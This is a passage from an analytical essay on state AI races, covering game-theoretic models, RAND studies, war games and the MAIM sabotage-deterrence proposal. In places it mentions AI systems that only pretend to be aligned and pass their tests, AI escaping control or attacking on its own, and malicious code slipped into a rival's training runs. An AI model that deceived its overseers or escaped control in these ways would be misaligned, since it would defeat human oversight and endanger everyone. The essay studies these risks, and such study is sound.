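The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had been safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those who were behind chose it less often.

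It is hard to draw conclusions about governments from this experiment. The players risked a couple of pounds of their winnings, while a state that loses control of an AI system could harm everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would have been without one. And 56% is close to the 50% that random choices would produce. The results give some support to the idea that people match a rival's carelessness, and officials might do the same.

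### Does safety cost much speed?

All of these races depend on the assumption that precautions slow a developer down. But a government that wants AI for its army or its economy presumably wants AI that follows orders. An air force would gain little from getting a drone a year early if the drone sometimes bombed its own base. One reader argued in *AI arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper on the online forum LessWrong, that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world.

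*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a military version of this argument. If the United States lowers its safety thresholds to adopt AI faster than China, it could end up weaker, with unreliable systems that adversaries can exploit. That risk is a good reason for a state to be careful, but the paper presents it as a warning about the direction of American policy, which implies that a state can misjudge its own interests.

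Safety research might even be necessary for progress. *Machines of faithful obedience*, an essay on the same forum, points out that developers find it very hard to train AI on tasks too difficult for people to supervise. It argues that they will have to solve this problem to reach superhuman AI, and that they will be able to. If so, no state could win the race by ignoring the problem. AI systems might also only pretend to be aligned, and a critic of the essay doubts that researchers will have a robust answer to this by the time such systems could cause huge problems. The critic thinks developers might find one only after a dangerous period in which they use AI systems to do the safety work.

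Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one of the main arguments for racing as the claim that it helps alignment research, because researchers learn more from advanced systems and can use them as assistants. This is a reason to want capable systems sooner, but racing doesn't give researchers more time with each one before the next arrives.

A state's own interest gives it more reason to pursue some kinds of safety than others. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harms caused by a system's incompetence from harms caused by a competent system pursuing the wrong goals. A drone that bombs its own runway is incompetent, and fixing it makes it a better weapon. But preventing a takeover by a highly capable system may mean keeping the system less capable, and if the work succeeds, the state that bought the system sees no improvement.

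A flaw of this second sort may also stay hidden until after deployment. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines deceptive alignment as misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears benign. A defence minister might have to choose between a system that is under control and one that only seems to be. Both would pass their tests, and the one tested less would be ready sooner, so a minister who sincerely wanted control could still pick the wrong one.

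Racers might skip even precautions that barely slow them down. In Han and colleagues' short race, a player who is slightly faster takes the whole prize. If unsafe development is only 1% faster, then under their formula safe strategies have the advantage only when the chance of a setback is above 67%. If it is 50% faster, the threshold is 78%. This is less worrying when luck also affects who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a 1% advantage barely improves the chance of winning unless the race is extremely decisive.

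Developers could supply much of the evidence needed to settle the dispute. They could record how many weeks and how much computing power each precaution took, whether it made the finished system better or worse at its job, and when each serious flaw was found. Wanting a useful system does much to make it safe if most flaws appear in training or early use, while the owner can still fix them, but not if serious flaws keep appearing after deployment in systems that passed their tests.

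The most useful evidence would be how developers behave when a rival has just caught up. If they keep searching for hidden flaws as well as the faults that customers notice, competition is doing less harm than models of racing predict. OpenAI reportedly withheld computing power from research on aligning superhuman systems, the kind of work a race would be expected to cut first. But that is a single case, and it involves a company rather than a state. Records from today's systems would also provide little evidence about flaws that appear only in much more capable ones.

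## Which game rival states are playing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of safety levels, the teams have already joined a race. A state must first decide whether to race, and its best choice may depend on what it expects its rival to do.

Most of the argument is about two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. In both, two states choose between racing and holding back, and each would rather both hold back than both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back. In a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

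### Two payoff tables

The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* gives it these payoffs, with the American payoff first in each pair:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

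Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each state does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

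Whether cooperation can last depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by breaking an agreement even if it fully trusts its rival. Only a penalty large enough to change the payoffs would stop it, and no authority above the United States and China can impose one. In a trust dilemma, a state breaks the agreement only if it fears that its rival will. With the payoffs in the second table, holding back is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even imperfect verification could sustain a deal, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race.

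Nuclear weapons have produced both games, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong. Suppose that building a bomb costs 1 and that a state with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. Each state then builds one whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Once both sides can retaliate, the decision to use the bomb is a different game. A state that strikes first suffers retaliation, so it prefers peace if it expects peace. But if it expects an attack, it may prefer to strike first and destroy some of its rival's weapons.

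Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma in three steps. The table shows one state's payoffs:

| | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

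They intend the numbers only as a ranking. The first step makes the race worse but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. The last step matters most, because a 5 for mutual restraint would beat even the original 4 for racing alone. They chose 5 because they think cooperation would make AI safer and might ease military tensions. They could have made a stronger case by also lowering the payoff for racing alone, since a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI.

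### A worked example

An invented example shows where one game turns into the other. Count winning safely as 1, losing as 0 and catastrophe as −*C*. If both states pause, they develop AI slowly and safely, and each wins half the time. A state that races alone always wins, but with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both race, the risk is 25%, and each wins half the time when catastrophe does not happen. One state's average payoffs are then:

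| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| It races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.375 − 0.25*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 is greater than 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which means when *C* is above 2.33. If the rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above 3.75. Three values of *C* give three different situations:

| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Result |
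|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.15 | 0.125 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.375 | Trust dilemma |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.875 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

As *C* rises from 2.33 to 3.75, a state quickly needs less confidence that its rival will pause to justify pausing itself. When *C* is 2.5, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 83% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 43% when *C* is 3 and 12.5% when *C* is 3.5.

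*C* measures how much worse catastrophe is than losing, compared with how much better winning is than losing. A government that thinks losing is as bad as catastrophe has a *C* of zero, and in this example it always races.

That conclusion depends on what a pause means. In the example, one state still wins after a pause. Katzke and Futerman instead imagine that neither state builds superintelligence, and that each cares above all about its own survival. Suppose survival is worth 1, and catastrophe and domination by the rival are both worth 0. If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 1. If only one races, it gets 0.85 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 0.375. This is a trust dilemma even though defeat is as bad as catastrophe. A state that wants only to be left alone therefore has a reason to hold back at any level of risk, if its rival will. A state that wants to dominate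 will do the same only if it thinks catastrophe is much worse than defeat.

### Whether holding back reduces the risk

In the worked example, a second racer raises the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 25%. Suppose instead that the risk is 15% whether one state races or both do. If its rival races, a state then gets 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing and −0.15*C* by pausing. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so the state should race however bad catastrophe would be.

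Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, make this assumption. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

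(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is a country's gain, before counting the danger, from accelerating when its rival does not. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1. If *c* is 3, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma. But if the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear *c* whether or not the first country joins in, and its gain from doing so is still 2.

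They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Countries earn ordinary returns from AI along the way. If those returns are higher when both are careful than when both rush, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, because a country that cheats loses many rounds of the higher returns. The threat is weaker when AGI is likely to arrive soon, because fewer rounds are left to lose. The threat also works only if each country notices when the other cheats. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that cumulative risks such as misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

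The LessWrong post uses a simpler model, in which a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. The race becomes a trust dilemma once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, although fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. In a comment, the author adds that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, each side might prefer to pause whatever the other did.

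*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion, that the prospect of a larger disaster does nothing to deter rivals from trying to deploy AGI first. In its model, two players decide when to deploy, and the first to do so takes nearly all the benefit. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer the same loss, so the loss cancels out when each player compares deploying first with coming second.

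Suppose AGI is worth 20 if it works, deploying it costs 10, and it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 100. A player that deploys first can expect to lose 14, since 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. One that lets its rival deploy can expect to lose 20. Each would rather go first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. By Tan's formulas, players in this example deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. He calls the range between them the "suicide region". If the disaster costs each player 1,000, players still deploy at 12.5, but the expected value is positive only above 262.5.

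The region would disappear if the loser were guaranteed a large enough share of the prize (40% in the first example). Liability for unsafe deployment could also eliminate it by making a disaster worse for the deployer than for its rival. A company might face such liability under domestic law, but it is harder to see who would impose it on a superpower.

A state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the disaster. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 and a state thinks its own system is 10 percentage points less likely to cause one, the premium is 10. The states most afraid of catastrophe could therefore be the quickest to deploy, if they trust their own engineers more than their rival's.

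Tan says his model differs from RAND's because his players are already racing and each takes the other's acceleration for granted. His result is close to the right-hand column of RAND's table, where the rival accelerates. It is a serious warning about a race that nobody can stop, but it does not show that two states would refuse to stop if they could do so together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. In July 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing low government investment and freely released models. They also warned that one state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too.

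In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach almost the opposite result about large risks. They model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

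They summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth the same to a firm. Its size determines which patterns of behaviour are stable:

| Effective hazard | Stable pattern | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

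Under pacing, firms that are level advance only as fast as safety research does. A firm that is ahead may wait for its rival and for safety research to catch up. In the middle region, as in a trust dilemma, two firms might pace or race depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models before release. It may also come too late, when the leader is already so far ahead of safety research that it would rather keep racing than wait.

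In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger deters firms because the leader can reduce it by pausing. The most advanced system then stops improving until the leader's rival catches up, and the leader can start again at any time. In Tan's model, deployment is final, and a player that waits just lets its rival run the same risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. An American pause would fit their model at first, but public Chinese models are only about three months behind, so the United States would not control the frontier for long by pausing alone.

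### When one state is ahead

The worked example treats the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, allows one to be ahead, and finds four possible results:

- Preemption, in which both race.
- Trust, in which both would rather pause together, but each races if it expects the other to.
- Safe Harmony, in which both pause.
- Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races.

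A state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses is safe but less likely to win. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5%, but in one large survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters as bad as extinction.

Besides the size of the lead, the results depend on *C*, the winner's advantage *W* and technological uncertainty σ. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If it is 0.7, the loser gets 0.3. The larger σ is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins. The paper's formulas give these ranges of *C* for two equally capable states:

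| *W* | σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Rival states can agree on a pause more easily when the prize for winning is smaller. Greater uncertainty also makes agreement easier, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

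A small lead can be more dangerous than none. In the first row's case, if one state has a lead that would let it win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, both race whenever *C* is below 2.8, compared with 1.6 for equal states. The follower has more to gain from racing, and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore the follower. If the lead is large enough to win 88% of the time, both race only when *C* is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause.

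Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. Their evidence includes experts' open letters, new government AI safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. The evidence shows growing concern, but not how governments weigh catastrophe against defeat, which is what *C* measures. They also treat each state as a single rational player, though they acknowledge that a party facing an election might put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest.

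### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

The payoffs in all these games depend on how much better it is to come first. People who favour a race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that it would be intolerable for a rival to gain it.

Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument, but reply that it also makes losing control more dangerous and more likely. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. Losing control is more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals who saw gradual progress could catch up, steal the technology or attack. A sudden jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on a far more capable one.

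Anyone who expects superintelligence to be a decisive weapon will find the first part of the argument hard to reject. The second part is less certain, because one state might pull ahead gradually while its rivals fail to respond. Katzke and Futerman consider this possible but unlikely. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, so someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept their reasoning and still want to race.

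They also explain why a rational state might take the risk. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad would build it, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

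A government that thought extinction worse than domination might also hold back. Assuming China would have the same 10% chance of losing control, the United States should hold back if it considers loss of control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton went much further when he discussed the wartime fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

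James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between a state's size and its safety, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not let another state conquer it safely, unless AI also made possible either a first strike that destroyed all its nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

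A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. The other side could make the attack harder by using decoys, or by keeping missile submarines in a large lake, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them. A missile defence would have to stop weapons that change course at random, and an enemy could instead smuggle small nuclear bombs across the border. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he considers such powers fanciful.

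His argument is weaker if AI progress is very fast, because moving submarines and building new weapons can take years. But the attacker would also need time to build its new weapons and train troops to use them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even if a large enough lead would be decisive, a state might never get one. On an illustrative scale of AI capability, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival could also steal the leader's models. Security experts rate defences on a separate five-level scale, and only defences at level five can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025. An intelligence explosion might create a large enough gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that had lost control of its AI would have no advantage.

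If these doubts are correct, winning is less valuable and a trust dilemma is more likely, but the danger of losing control falls by less. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening things an enemy values, such as its cities, and an escaped AI system might have nothing of that kind to lose. It could also do great harm without disarming any state. But if Fearon is right, part of Katzke and Futerman's argument fails too, because they infer how bad loss of control would be from the same military power that he doubts.

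In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on leaders' expectations about AI than on what it can do. Governments might also disagree about the danger. In the worked example, suppose that *C* is 1 for the United States and 3 for China. China would pause if it expected an American pause, but the United States races regardless of what China does, so China races too. If *C* were 5 for China, it would pause and the United States would race alone. A lasting agreement would require both governments to see the risk as serious enough, and each to believe that the other did.

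## Sabotage, preventive war and deterrence

In the games described so far, a state can only race or hold back. A state that fears falling behind could also try to stop its rival by corrupting the training of its models, or by hacking or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. Such attacks could make AI harder to control, but some strategists think the threat of them could deter states from starting reckless projects.

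### Why a state might attack

A state makes a preventive attack to stop the balance of power from shifting against it. An invented example shows when this might look rational. Suppose a state believes that a rival's project has a 50% chance of ruining it, either because the rival would dominate it or because the rival would lose control of its AI. Count ruin and major war as 0 and everything else as 1. If the state does nothing, it can expect 0.5. An attack carries a 20% chance of major war and otherwise stops the project with probability *s*, so it is worth

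0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − *s*)).

Attacking is better if *s* is above 25%. But if the state thought the project had only a 20% chance of ruining it, even an attack certain to stop the project would be no better than not attacking.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider similar factors without putting numbers on them. They ask what shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what its downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. A later version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, says an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages.

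RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI point the same way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first state to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. So persuading governments that AI is immensely powerful, which is probably necessary for a deal to slow it down, could also make an attack more likely.

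Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would have better weapons and less fear of retaliation. In that case the attacker would be the leading state. It might use the time it gained to be more careful, but the state it attacked would have a strong reason to hide whatever it rebuilt. No state has yet had AGI, so these are judgments about hypothetical scenarios.

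### What an attack would do to control

Developers who expect sabotage have good reason to work in secret. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that these developers might hide data centres underground or spread training across many sites. This secrecy would also shut out independent researchers, as other secrecy in a race does.

Developers would also have a reason to hurry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the critics of sabotage threats at RAND, argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack. If developers believed this, signs of an approaching attack would encourage them to skip tests.

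Sabotage could also damage the AI itself. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might slip malicious code into American training runs, or claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust its own models with military tasks. He presents this as a way to deny the United States a decisive advantage. But a government in a hurry might use the models anyway, without knowing what the saboteurs had changed.

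War would add to all these pressures. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### War games about an AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 runs of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represented two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covered two years. Every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its AI research effort before learning the others' choices, and it could keep its moves secret. A facilitator then decided what happened next. When a team deployed the most advanced AI in the game, dice rolls usually helped determine whether it was safe.

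Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, without giving an exact count, that in "quite a few" games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying that AI first. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories, mainly because computing power had become so valuable.

Military conflict never improved the ending. It left fewer data centres and researchers, destroyed safety research and gave teams a strong reason to rush AI into use. Some attacks came after the leading companies had neglected safety. But states that were behind also attacked when the leader had taken great care, because they feared living permanently under a rival's values, and a safe project gives as much reason for that fear as a reckless one.

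The facilitators came to believe that an attack was much less likely if the rivals had already agreed to respect each other's autonomy, whoever won. Such a promise is hard to believe, since nobody could hold the winner to it afterwards. Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any new AI that lacks the same safeguard. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much.

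These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study with one other researcher. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory. Most players came from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing China than a Western government. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI already.

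The rules may also have encouraged attacks, because teams could win by accumulating military or cyber power, and a player who starts a war on the last turn does not face the consequences. Still, the games show how an attack can follow from choices that seem sensible to each player. Another warning from the games is that no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

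### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could turn this temptation to attack into a source of restraint. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. It works in four steps:

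1. Rival states watch each other's AI projects.
2. Each state makes known which projects it would treat as a threat to its survival. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people.
3. If a rival starts such a project, the state disrupts it. It begins with covert sabotage and can move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.
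4. Each state expects this, so it avoids such projects and has a reason to accept inspections.

If a state can see and stop a rival's reckless AI project, it does not have to trust the rival's promises or judgment. Even a government willing to risk losing control could not finish such a project. Its rival would have reason to intervene, because an escaped superintelligence would threaten both states. In the prisoner's dilemma table from *Against racing to AGI*, a state gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. If the threat of sabotage cut the 4 to less than 3, the game would become a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

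Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states already have both the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI. They also want states to make the arrangement safer, with agreed escalation steps and verification methods. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

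Much of the criticism concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and easy to trace, that the victim can almost certainly strike back, and that both sides know this. Unlike a warhead, which does not launch itself, an AI system might also escape.

Tan shows what the ability to strike back does for nuclear deterrence. In his formula, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

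(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

where *I* is the cost of the attack, *D* is the damage if it fails, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If *I* is 10 and π is 90%, the prize must exceed 22 when *D* is 100, and 122 when *D* is 1,000. Greater potential damage therefore makes a first strike less attractive. It has no such effect in Tan's AGI race, where the loser cannot strike back.

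MAIM could avoid that problem, because a state would attack before its rival finished building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM therefore does not depend on retaliation, or on knowing who carried out an attack. This answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's objections. But attacking first makes it even more important for a state to know what its rival is doing and when to act.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), uses research on deterrence to set out seven conditions for success:

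1. A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. Its rival can tell when it crosses that line.
3. Its rival can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the state would gain.
7. The state takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble with most of them.

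### Seeing and stopping a project

A foreign government can photograph a data centre more easily than it can find out what the computers inside are doing. Abecassis points out that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. A model can also become much more capable after its main training has ended. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard reliable observation is.

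Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that most AI laboratories have remarkably lax security, so spies could learn a great deal about what goes on inside. But any improvement in security would weaken this argument, including precautions that developers take against theft.

Inspections would help if rivals accepted them. Hendrycks and his co-authors say a state could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. He thinks the state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspected project, but that would be closer to blackmail and could provoke a wider conflict.

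A state that finds a dangerous AI project may not be able to stop it through sabotage. If saboteurs spoil a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis expects an attack on AI chips to face similar limits, since developers could switch off the power before the attack spread far. In tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never halted them.

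Delaney is more optimistic that attacks could cause long delays, because computing power is currently very concentrated and moving it to protected sites would take a lot of time and money. He also notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. That would be an act of nuclear war, so an American president might doubt that China would risk it.

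*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its AI project, because giving it up also means losing it. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a state that carries on still has a 20% chance of success. Deterring it would take some further punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks such attacks would be much more likely to escalate.

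Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If its rivals threatened only projects that used the riskiest methods, it might also choose safer ones. Both effects could slow a project, but a delay makes AI easier to control only if developers use some of the time for safety. A developer trying to make up for lost time might spend less time on safety instead.

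### When to attack, and what happens next

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event, AI systems can take over research gradually. A state could therefore keep edging towards full automation without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A rival that waits for full automation before acting may have too little time. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence, but Abecassis thinks the transition could happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

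Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But a government might not notice when a rival's AI systems began to do most of the research, whereas everyone would notice a grid failure.

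Abecassis would set the limit earlier, on the factories that make advanced chips or on the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to act, but some of AI's benefits would be delayed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier limits may be needed, and think inspections could help to enforce them. The two sides disagree less on this point than in the rest of their argument, though a ban on large data centres would require states to give up far more than a ban on fully automated AI research.

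Even a well-chosen red line might not make the threat believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to some cyberattacks, so China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues fear instead that states would attack too readily. They expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and call the resulting balance potentially "highly unstable". An AI system that attacked on its own could add to the confusion.

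Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if no one adopted MAIM. They think agreed steps of escalation would make war less likely, because a state could show its alarm with a small cyberattack and give its rival a chance to back down. They are right that states could attack each other's AI projects without MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

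*Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to doubt that the arrangement would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum like that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, but they warn that AI may improve surveillance and defences until covert sabotage no longer works. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable".

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it is 60% likely to carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States is then 60% likely to back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. These are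 one researcher's judgments, and even if a slowdown succeeded, neither country would necessarily use it to make AI safe.

### Protecting AI or leaving it exposed

Under MAIM, states are supposed to leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Delaney writes that for the United States this might mean building data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what the projects were doing and would not need missiles to stop them. A government that preferred to race would instead protect its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

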